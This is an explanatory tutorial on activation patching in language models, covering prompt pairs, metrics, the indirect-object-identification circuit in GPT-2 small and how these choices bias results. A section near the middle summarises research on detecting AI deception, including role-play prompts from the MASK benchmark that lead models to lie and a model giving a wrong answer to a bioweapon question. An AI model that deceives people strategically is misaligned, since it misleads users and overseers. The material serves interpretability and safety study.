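# Choosing prompts and metrics for causal interventions on language models

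## What activation patching measures, and the choices it depends on

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an intermediate value with the corresponding value from a run on another input, and measures how much the output changes. If it changes, the part that computed the value has a causal role in the behaviour, at least for those two inputs. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it.

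A patching experiment produces a number for each part of the model, and that number depends on the experimenter's choices as well as on the model. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) kept the model and the task fixed, varied how they altered the prompt and scored the output, and got different lists of important parts.

### The parts of a language model

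A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between logits.

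Between the input and the logits, a transformer (the standard design for language models) keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, in these models always earlier ones, and an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at a single position. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

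$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the attention contribution and $m_i^{(l)}$ the MLP contribution. Since the contributions add up, a researcher can take one out and put another in its place without touching the rest of the sum. Anything open to this treatment counts as a component: a head, an MLP layer, or the connection between two of them. GPT-2 small, the model in many of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers label the heads by layer and number, so that 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

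### Three runs on one sentence

The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The model has to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice, and Mary, the indirect object, appears once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task and reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, apparently by a stricter measure than whether the indirect object's logit is higher than the subject's.

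The sentence above is the clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour. The experiment also needs a counterfactual prompt, which many papers call the corrupted prompt, altered so that the behaviour or its answer changes. Here, changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to", and the right answer becomes "John". Both prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every activation in one run has a counterpart at the same position in the other. The score in this example is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

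1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, stores the activations and records the score. Suppose it is 3.5.
2. In the counterfactual run, the researcher does the same with the counterfactual prompt. The model now favours "John", and the score is, say, −3.5.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs the model on one of the two prompts again but overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the other. The model computes everything downstream of that component afresh.

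Patching in the third run can go in either direction. Noising puts a counterfactual activation into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. If overwriting the output of one head drops the score from 3.5 to 2.1, the patching effect is −1.4. Denoising puts a clean activation into the counterfactual run to see what restores the behaviour. A useful head might raise the score from −3.5 to −2.1, an effect of +1.4. The two effects are the same size in these invented figures, but they can differ.

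The researcher then repeats the third run for every component of interest. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each one takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts, or more if the experiment treats each token position separately.

### Where the method came from

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted the idea from causal inference, building on Judea Pearl's 2001 account of mediation. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also acts on the disease, so part of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse",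 the ratio rose to about 13.1. To find how much of this shift passed through a given neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to its value from the "man" run, which is now called noising. Researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any number of interventions, whereas a clinical trial can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug. For attention heads, they used sentences that test which person a pronoun refers to, and found that intervening on ten heads of GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144.

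A second line of work tested for a specific change in the output, not just any change. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) start with a hypothesis about what a location in the network stores, then predict the exact output when its value is replaced with one from another run. Their example is a network that adds three numbers. If a location stores the sum of the first two, then running the network on (1, 2, 3) with that location's value taken from a run on (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They call the swap an interchange intervention and credit it to a 2020 paper by Geiger and others. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gave it a general formal definition.

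Meng and colleagues used denoising to look for stored facts and called the method causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the subject's token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). Then they restored one internal state at a time. On average across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same procedure to models that fill in masked tokens instead of predicting strictly from left to right.

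### The effect of a component

One formula covers most of this. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the effect of a component in a form that, for a model without randomness, comes to

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $e$ is the component, $x$ is the clean prompt and $x'$ is the counterfactual prompt. $M_e(x)$ is the activation of $e$ when the model runs on $x$. $M$ stands for "mediator", the role aspirin plays in Pearl's example. $Y(x, m)$ is the metric, a single number that scores the model's output when it runs on $x$ with the activation of $e$ set to $m$. The first term is the score of the patched run. The second is the score of the clean run, because setting $e$ to the value it already takes on $x$ changes nothing.

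As written, the formula describes noising, and if the metric is the logit difference, a component that supports the behaviour gets a negative score. Exchanging $x$ and $x'$, while keeping $Y$ as "Mary" minus "John", gives denoising, and supporting components then get positive scores. Méloux and colleagues point out that several widely used tools for finding circuits compute the denoising version, so readers need to know the direction of patching to interpret the sign of a published effect. Many papers also rescale the effect. Zhang and Nanda divide the denoising effect on the logit difference by the gap between the clean and counterfactual runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In the invented example above, the head restored 1.4 of a gap of 7, which gives a rescaled score of 0.2.

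Researchers seldom care about a single pair of prompts. For a dataset of $n$ pairs they report the mean:

$$\hat{S}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x'_i)$$

Méloux and colleagues treat this as an estimate of the average over all the prompts the dataset represents. The individual effects being averaged can differ considerably between pairs.

The experimenter chooses every term on the right-hand side except the model. The clean prompts determine which behaviour is studied, and the counterfactual prompts determine what changes. $M_e(x')$ is one possible replacement value; zero or an average activation could be used instead. $Y$ determines which changes in the output are measured.

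### Two conditions for a non-zero effect

The first condition for a nonzero effect is that the component's activation differs between the two prompts. If it is the same on both, then $M_e(x') = M_e(x)$, so the two terms in the formula are equal and the effect is zero under any metric.

The second condition for a nonzero effect is that the change in the activation must change the metric. Even if the activation changes, the effect is zero when $Y(x, M_e(x'))$ equals $Y(x, M_e(x))$. This happens when the change doesn't affect the output, or when it alters the output without changing the score.

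For small changes, calculus puts the two conditions side by side:

$$S(e, x, x') \approx \nabla_m Y(x, m)\Big|_{m = M_e(x)} \cdot \big(M_e(x') - M_e(x)\big)$$

The gradient on the left of the product measures how strongly the metric responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. The bracket is the change that the prompt pair produces. The product is zero if either factor is zero, or if the activation changes only in directions that don't affect the metric. Attribution patching, a fast substitute for running the model once per component, uses this approximation as its estimate. Because the estimate relies on the slope at a single point, it can be badly off when the change is large and the metric is nonlinear. The exact formula avoids this error, but it also gives a nonzero effect only if the prompt pair changes the activation and the metric responds to that change.

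Suppose a hypothetical attention head adds 2 to the logit of every name whenever the sentence calls for a name next. The head matters for answering "Mary", because without it the model would put more probability on words such as "the". The two prompts from before both end in "gave a bottle of milk to" and call for a name, so the head has the same output on each. The first condition therefore fails, and patching the head between these prompts gives a score of zero on any metric.

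A different counterfactual prompt fixes this problem. A name is unlikely to follow "John and Mary went to the store. John spilled a bottle of milk on", so the head now adds nothing on the counterfactual run, and noising it in the clean run lowers the logits for both "Mary" and "John" by 2. The logit difference therefore doesn't change, and the head scores zero again, this time because the second condition fails.

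The probability of "Mary", by contrast, would fall sharply. Take a prompt with GPT-2 small's average figures, a logit difference of 3.56 and a probability of 49% for the indirect object, and assume that all the probability outside the two names sits on words that are not names. Lowering both names by 2 then cuts the probability of "Mary" from 49% to about 12%, and the logit difference is still 3.56. (The calculation leaves out the model's final normalisation step and any reaction from later layers.)

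Whether the two zeros are a fault depends on the question. They are useful for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, because they exclude a head that isn't involved in that choice. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it an advantage of the logit difference that it is unaffected by the components that decide whether a name comes next. But for someone studying how the model comes to say "Mary" at all, the same experiment has missed a necessary component. A zero means that the component did not carry this particular difference to this particular score, though the model may still use it.

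### The circuit behind the IOI task

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, a subset of the model's components that they claim carries out the behaviour. Three *name movers* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) act at the last token of the prompt, attend mostly to the indirect object, and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Two *negative name movers* (10.7 and 11.10) lower the logit of the name they attend to, so patching them improves the score. Four *S-inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) help the name movers find the right name by steering their attention away from the subject. The S-inhibition heads use signals computed at the second "John". *Duplicate-token heads* attend from there to the first "John" and mark the name as repeated. *Induction heads* reach the same result by attending to the token just after the first "John",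 where *previous-token heads* have copied the name. The last class, the eight *backup name movers*, mostly takes over when the name movers fail.

The list of 26 heads depends on both conditions from the previous section. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a variant that lets a change travel only along chosen connections. Their counterfactual prompts kept the sentence structure but used three unrelated names, and their metric was the logit difference. The counterfactual sentences still call for a name, so they would not change the output of the imaginary head that raises all names. The metric compares two names, so it would not register that head's effect either. The head would be missing from the list however large its effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues chose this set-up knowingly, and say that their averaged replacement values preserve constant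 information, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name. They also left the MLP layers unexamined, although knocking out every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

Knocking out important heads can barely change the metric. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads began copying the name instead. Judged by that figure alone, the name movers would look almost irrelevant to the answer, even though they write it in the intact model.

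## Prompts on which the model shows the behaviour

Activation patching traces whatever the model does on the chosen prompts, even if that isn't the behaviour the researcher means to study. Wang and colleagues could look for an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit because GPT-2 small does the task. If the model had failed at it, or found the right name in some other way, patching would still have given every head a score, and the researchers could not have detected the mistake from the scores alone.

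### Building the clean set

Most of the work comes before the first patch.

1. State the behaviour as a rule that takes an input to an output. "The model knows who gets the milk" doesn't settle the right answer for a new prompt. "Of the two names in the first sentence, output the one that does not appear again" does.
2. List cheaper strategies that would often give the same answer, and write prompts on which the rule and those strategies disagree.
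3. Run the unpatched model on both prompts of every pair. Record accuracy and the metric separately for each kind of prompt, and compare the accuracy with what guessing would achieve, which is 50% when there are two possible answers.
4. Check that the metric differs clearly between the clean and the counterfactual prompt, and in the same direction on nearly all pairs. If the gap is small, a patch has little to break or restore, and dividing by the gap to rescale the effects magnifies noise.
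5. Patch.

### A shortcut that gives the right answer

Suppose that every clean prompt in an IOI dataset names the subject first, as in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The IOI rule gives "Mary", but so does the simpler strategy of repeating the second name in the text. Suppose also that the model has two relevant heads. A position head adds 3 to the logit of the second name, and a repetition head adds 1 to the logit of the name that appears only once. To make the counterfactual prompts, the researcher swaps the names throughout, which gives "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the counterfactual. The model is right on both prompts, and the gap between the two logit differences is large, at 8.

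Noising the position head reverses its contribution, so the score falls from 4 to −2, an effect of −6. Noising the repetition head has an effect of only −2. The researcher would conclude that the position head is mainly responsible for identifying the indirect object, although its output doesn't depend on which name appears twice.

The model fails when the names appear in the other order. On "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the position head adds 3 to "John" and the repetition head adds 1 to "Mary", so the score is −2 and the model gives the wrong answer. On a dataset with equal numbers of both orders, it would be right half the time, which looks like guessing. A researcher who split the accuracy by order would find 100% on one and 0% on the other.

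If the repetition head instead adds 4, the model is right in both orders, with scores of 7 and 1, and its answers follow the rule. But the choice of prompts still changes the measured effect of the position head. Noising this head has an effect of −6 when the subject comes first, as before, and +6 when the subject comes second, because there the head works against the right answer. These effects cancel over a balanced dataset, while noising the repetition head has an effect of −8 in either order. A researcher who used only subject-first prompts would report that both heads support the behaviour.

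Real models are less tidy. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied why language models fail to close parentheses in code. They generated prompts from four templates. Each starts with a comment such as `#print the string 691` and continues with a line that leaves one to four parentheses open, from `print(691` to `print(str(str(str(691`. All seven models have a single token for each of `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))`, so the right answer is always one token. Each template supplied 350 prompts for finding components, 150 for tuning and 150 for testing, and only the three-digit number varied. The unpatched models had these accuracies:

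| Model | One open | Two open | Three open | Four open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

GPT-2 XL's accuracies on the first two templates don't establish that it follows the rule "close every open parenthesis". The strategy "answer `))` if the line contains `str(`, and `)` otherwise" would produce exactly the accuracies in the GPT-2 XL row. The study does not show that the model uses this strategy, but the templates with one or two open parentheses can't rule it out. A line such as `print(str(691), 691` could distinguish the two, because it needs a single `)` and the strategy would answer `))`.

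Rai and colleagues found similar narrowness inside the models. They projected each head's output onto the vocabulary to see which of the four closing tokens it raised most, and counted the head as accurate on a template if that token was correct at least 70% of the time. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were accurate on exactly one template, six on two, and one on all four. A head that raises `)` whatever the input would score 100% on the first template without tracking parentheses. The projection shows only what a head writes directly to the output, so it is weaker evidence than patching about what the model relies on, but it gives an idea of how many irrelevant heads could appear relevant when tested on a single template.

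Rival strategies can also be mistaken for a preference when neither answer is right. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied models that take in both speech and text and tend to follow the text when the two conflict. In one example, one input says Stoppard has been married three times and the other says twice, and the model has to choose between options A and B. A model that always picked the same letter, or followed whichever input came last, could seem to prefer text, so Cho and colleagues randomised the letters and tested both orders. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of cases when speech came first, but in 50% or slightly fewer when text came first. Testing only the first order would have suggested a strong preference for text. Ultravox, the other model, favoured the text in both orders, at 56% to 66%. When speech and text agreed, both models answered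 more than 90% of the English questions correctly, so the conflict results don't come from an inability to do the task.

When Cho and colleagues replaced the activations of the text-processing circuit with averages, Qwen2-Audio's rate of following the speech on one type of question in the conflict prompts rose from 33% to 82%. They conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. But the prompts permitted only two answers, so anything that made the model follow the text less often would make it follow the speech more often. A text circuit that did not suppress the audio, but contributed more to the logits, could give the same result.

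### Keeping only the prompts the model gets right

Researchers often drop prompts on which the model fails. Rai and colleagues did this when they used activation patching to find circuits, as a baseline for their own method. To reduce noise in the scores, they kept only the clean prompts that the model answered correctly and sampled more until the set was back to full size. Where possible, they also required the model to prefer the counterfactual answer on the counterfactual prompt.

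This filter changes what the average patching effect describes. GPT-2 small is right on 49% of the prompts with three open parentheses. Suppose that noising some head has an effect of −1.4 on the prompts the model gets right and no effect on the rest. The average effect is then −1.4 with the filter and about −0.7 without it. The filtered average describes the head's role when the model succeeds, and the unfiltered average understates that role because it includes prompts on which the model fails. The filtered average is usually better for locating a mechanism, but it applies only to prompts the model gets right. These prompts differ only in their three-digit number, which does not affect how many parentheses are open. The filter would therefore select numbers on which the model happens to succeed, and readers can only know this if the paper reports the accuracy before filtering.

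Keeping only the prompts that a model answers correctly also keeps its lucky guesses. With two possible answers, a model that works out the answer on 40% of prompts and guesses on the rest is right 70% of the time. After filtering, accuracy is 100% by construction, but the model guessed on three in seven of the remaining prompts. Requiring a minimum logit difference as well should remove some of these guesses, though it selects more strongly for easy cases.

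If a model almost never succeeds, filtering leaves almost no prompts to patch. Rai and colleagues report no circuit for six of their 28 combinations of model and template, all with an accuracy of 0% or 1%. They then ranked heads by their average patching effect across templates and amplified the top ones to see whether accuracy improved. This failed on prompts with four open parentheses in the three smaller GPT-2 models. The filter had limited the rankings for these models to prompts with at most three open parentheses, but that does not seem to explain the failure, because amplification worked in GPT-2 XL, whose ranking came from prompts with at most two. Rai and colleagues suggest that patching also picks out heads that move information between earlier tokens, and that amplifying these heads disrupts the model. When they added five such heads to a set that had raised GPT-2 medium's accuracy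 to about 100%, accuracy dropped to 4%.

A study of a model's errors has to include prompts that the model gets wrong. Rai and colleagues' method ranked heads on all the prompts, including those that the model got wrong, and amplified the heads that most reliably raised the right token. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads took accuracy on prompts with three and four open parentheses from 0% to about 100%. The model already had heads that favoured the right answer, but other components outweighed them. Filtering for correct answers would have removed every prompt that shows this.

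Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied why language models sometimes still give the right answer when a prompt is damaged by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by inserting irrelevant sentences. For each damaged prompt, they moved the activation at the last token step by step from its clean value to its damaged one, and compared the change in the logit with a straight-line prediction from the slope at the clean value. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was close whether or not the model answered the damaged prompt correctly. At the full distance, the error was about eight times larger for the prompts it answered incorrectly. Attribution patching relies on the same kind of straight-line estimate, so a researcher who validates it only on prompts that the model answers correctly may overestimate its accuracy on the others.

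### Pairs with different token lengths

The simplest way to give paired prompts equal token counts is to discard the pairs that don't match, but the discarded pairs are rarely a random sample. In an IOI dataset, common names tend to be one token long and rarer names several, so requiring single-token names leaves mostly common names.

Requiring prompts to have equal token lengths can exclude entire conditions or models. Garg and Beck tested four kinds of damage but could patch only replacement and misspelling in pretrained models, because deletions and insertions shift every later token. Their account of where repair happens in these models therefore omits deletion, one of the two kinds of damage that hurt accuracy most. In a side experiment on arithmetic, Rai and colleagues used only numbers between 0 and 500 so that each would be a single token, and left out Llama 2 7B and CodeLlama because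 they split numbers into digits.

Cho and colleagues measured the preference for text in eight languages but ran their patching experiments only in English, to keep the paired prompts structurally identical. The preference is comparatively weak in English. In Ultravox, the gap between following the text and following the speech was 14 percentage points in English, the smallest of the eight languages, and 34 in Chinese. In Qwen2-Audio, it was 13 points in English, smaller than in every other language except French, and 36 in Arabic. The patching results don't show whether the components found in English also produce the preference in languages where it is stronger.

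Researchers can rewrite prompts instead of discarding them. Cho and colleagues had a language model rephrase their sentences to the required length without changing the answer, converted them to speech with small adjustments to speed and padding, and discarded only the recordings that still didn't match. That left between 246 and 431 prompts for each combination of model, question type and input. Rai and colleagues made counterfactuals with an edit that preserves length. They replaced the token `(` with the single token `((`, which changes how many parentheses need closing and leaves every other token in place.

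### Prompts from a single source

A set of prompts can pass all these checks and still be too narrow if every prompt comes from the same kind of text. The best-known demonstration, which doesn't involve patching, is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues wanted to know what individual neurons in the language model BERT represent, so they ran it on a large set of sentences, picked a neuron in the final layer and read the ten sentences that activated it most.

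Each of three datasets would have supported a different, confident label for neuron 221. Its top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to historical events, or perhaps just to sentences that open with a date. On a sample of novels, its top sentences described characters handling a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

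Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the exercise with 25 randomly chosen neurons and four datasets. As a control, they mixed in random sets of ten sentences without telling the annotators which sets were random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets of top sentences and in 14% of the random sets. The patterns within a dataset were therefore real, but each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in the activation space looked just as meaningful as neurons. The patterns differ between datasets partly because each dataset occupies its own region of that space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different cluster for each dataset.

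Some directions did keep their meaning. For 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, depending on the dataset, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own results may escape the illusion because it studies neurons tied to one next token and draws its prompts from varied text. It concedes that a neuron that is most active in only one kind of text could still mislead.

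Unlike reading top sentences, patching tests whether a component affects the output, but a narrow dataset limits both methods. An average effect over Quora questions may not hold for other prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports no claims about the model's behaviour outside the distribution of prompts used.

### Behaviours that a prompt may only imitate

Sometimes a model shows the behaviour being studied because the prompt instructs it to. This is hard to avoid with deception, because finding the components behind lying requires prompts on which the model lies. Chat models have tended not to lie unprompted, so researchers commonly give them a role in a story that encourages deceit.

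Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such prompts produce the behaviour that matters for safety, strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent at a facility that has had a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, in the style of a novel, describing its ramrod posture. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been doing something closer to writing fiction, and an author who writes a lying character deceives nobody.

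Smith and colleagues collected some evidence for this reading. They asked several Google models whether MASK's prompts were likely to occur in real use, and every model except Gemma rated most groups of these prompts far less plausible than prompts from real applications. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess what job each prompt's writer had, it often named AI safety researcher for MASK's prompts but rarely for the real ones. They admit that the first question is leading and that a model may not consider realism until asked.

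Their paper concerns detectors, but the difficulty also applies to patching. Suppose a researcher patches between a prompt that instructs the model to lie about a fact and one that instructs it to tell the truth. Even if accuracy is perfect on both prompts and the gap in the metric is very large, the components with the largest effects might be the ones that process the instruction or maintain a character. These would respond the same way to an instruction to answer in French. None of the baseline measurements would reveal this, because the model does exactly what the rule predicts.

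Doing as the prompt says is another simple strategy that can look like deception, and researchers can test for it with prompts on which the two would lead to different behaviour. Smith and colleagues recommend using closely related scenarios that vary what the model has reason to believe. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door, as if it needed the toilet, because it wants to play outside. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. For a language model, the equivalent scenario is one where the listener already knows the truth, so a lie would achieve nothing.

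The model's own output can help show which behaviour a prompt elicits. In an early version of another dataset, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a deliberate lie, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. This suggests that the model was refusing in the required format more than trying to deceive anyone. It may also have been trying to deceive the user but failed to suppress its usual disclaimer.

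A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect, and after MASK prompts the model nearly always called itself Gemini again when simply asked to stop role-playing. Labelling an answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says under another prompt assumes that the model has the same beliefs under both. If one of the prompts has changed those beliefs, patching between the two would show where the model represents its identity and would reveal nothing about lying.

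### The case for artificial prompts

One response to these problems is to study the behaviour where it occurs naturally. Smith and colleagues see some merit in this, because a model that acts as an agent provides more evidence about its beliefs than one that only talks. But they expect natural cases to be at least as hard to label, since there are more possible explanations for what the model did. In 2025 they also thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings, in which case researchers would have no natural examples to patch.

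Control over the prompts matters even more for patching than for detection, because every clean prompt needs a partner that differs from it in one known respect. Ordinary text rarely contains such pairs, but researchers can write them from a template, which also lets them balance the order of names, randomise the answer letters and keep the length fixed. Cho and colleagues had natural recordings for only one sentence in each pair. They used synthetic speech for both sentences so that they could test each fact in both roles and be sure that the models weren't responding to a difference between recorded and generated voices.

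Results can be cleaner on artificial prompts than on other prompts. Cho and colleagues tried to correct the models' tendency to follow text over audio by copying audio activations from a late layer into an earlier one. With synthetic speech, this raised the rate of following the audio by 16 percentage points in Qwen2-Audio and 7 in Ultravox, averaged over languages. With natural voices, the gains were 13 and 2 points, but that test covered only one of the two pairings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Rai and colleagues also say that synthetic data may have exaggerated how well their method works.

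## The counterfactual prompt and what it traces

A prompt gives a model many things to work out at once, and patching finds only the components that handle whatever differs between the clean prompt and its counterfactual. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations hold the information that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Setting an activation to zero could damage any of these. A counterfactual prompt lets the researcher change one and keep the others:

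- **The landmark.** Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that identify the landmark and recall where it is.
- **The language.** Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the language of the prompt. The components that recall the fact may do the same work in both languages, in which case they won't show up.
- **The attribute.** To find the components that select which fact about the Colosseum to recall, the researcher keeps the landmark and patches between a prompt that ends "in the city of" and one that ends "in the country of".

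The score has to match what changes between the two prompts in a pair. It should be "Rome" minus "Paris" for the first pair, "Rome" minus "Roma" for the second, and "Rome" minus "Italy" for the third.

Patching between two prompts finds only components that behave differently on them. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any that recognise a political leader or establish that the answer is a country, because these do the same thing on both prompts. To find the components that establish that the answer is a country, a researcher could replace the Biden prompt with "Angela Merkel is married to", where the answer is a person.

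### Counterfactuals for the IOI sentence

The IOI sentence allows finer changes. The table below adapts the list that Heimersheim and Nanda give for "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The last column is a prediction based on the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe. "Movers" means both name movers and negative name movers.

| Change | Names in order | What changes | What stays fixed | Heads that should respond |
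|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | John, Mary, John | | | |
| New names | Alice, Bob, Alice | Both names | Position of the answer; one name repeats | Movers, previous-token; S-inhibition in part |
| Swapped roles | John, Mary, Mary | Which name repeats, so the answer and its position | The first sentence | Duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition, movers |
| Names exchanged throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The answer | Position of the answer; one name repeats | Movers, previous-token; S-inhibition in part |
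| Swapped positions | Mary, John, John | Position of the answer | The answer itself | Previous-token, duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition |
| Broken duplication | John, Mary, Alice | No name repeats | The first sentence | Duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition, movers |
| Three unrelated names ("ABC") | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names; no name repeats | Sentence structure; a name comes next | All classes |

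This table has separate rows for "names exchanged throughout" and "swapped positions" because the two changes trace different things. Heimersheim and Nanda have a single row for both. They describe the change as moving the names without changing which one is the subject, but in their example, "Mary, John, Mary", the subject changes from John to Mary and the answer stays in second place.

Word order also limits which activations a change can affect. GPT-2 small passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so changing the third name leaves all earlier activations unchanged. These include the activations just after the first "John", where the previous-token heads act, so neither swapping the roles nor using "John, Mary, Alice" can reveal those heads. Heimersheim and Nanda also list "Alice, Mary, John", which removes the duplication by changing the first name instead. This changes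 what the previous-token heads copy, so it can reveal them.

"ABC" has two meanings in the literature. Wang and colleagues use it for prompts with three unrelated names. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, it means replacing only the second mention of the subject with a third name, listed in the table as broken duplication. Two papers that report results on ABC prompts may therefore have traced different variables.

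### Two variables that change together

Swapping the roles of the names is a natural first choice, because both prompts are ordinary IOI sentences and the answer flips. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda used this swap to trace information through GPT-2 small by restoring the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In early layers, the answer could be recovered only by restoring the position of the third name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token without passing through the words in between.

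The experiment shows where the information about the third name is but, as Nanda points out, not what the model does with it. The model might detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and send that information to the last token. Or it might send the name "John" itself and work out at the last token which earlier name to avoid. Swapping the roles changes both the repeated name and the place where it first appeared, so the result fits either account.

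Wang and colleagues separated the two with further counterfactuals. They patched the output of all four S-inhibition heads at once into the clean run, taking the replacement from prompts that changed the repeated name, its first position, or both. The logit difference after each patch was:

| Repeated name in the counterfactual | Same first position as in the clean prompt | Other position |
|---|---|---|
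| The same name | 3.55 (no change) | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name from the clean prompt | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These values are close to a sum of two effects:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the heads carry the original position and −1 if they carry the other one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The formula's average error is 7% of the clean logit difference. Swapping the roles flips both variables and gives the bottom-right value, −3.16. From this pair alone, a researcher would see a drop of 6.71 but couldn't tell how much of it came from each variable. By the formula, about 70% comes from position.

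Swapping the positions gives the top-right value. This shows that a pair can be informative even if both prompts have the same right answer. The model should predict "Mary" in both unpatched runs, so the pair would fail the usual baseline check for a gap in the metric. But patching the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from one prompt into the other directs the name movers to the wrong position, and the model then ranks "John" above "Mary".

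Wang and colleagues used the same approach to narrow down what "position" means. They patched in the S-inhibition output from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of the subject, and the logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57. This suggests that the heads use the distance between the mentions rather than the absolute position of the first.

### Which token to change

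Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of token matters. They denoised each attention head of GPT-2 small on 500 IOI sentences, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They used six techniques, combining two ways of altering a token (replacing the name or adding noise to its embedding) with three metrics (logit difference, probability, and KL divergence). KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with the clean one.

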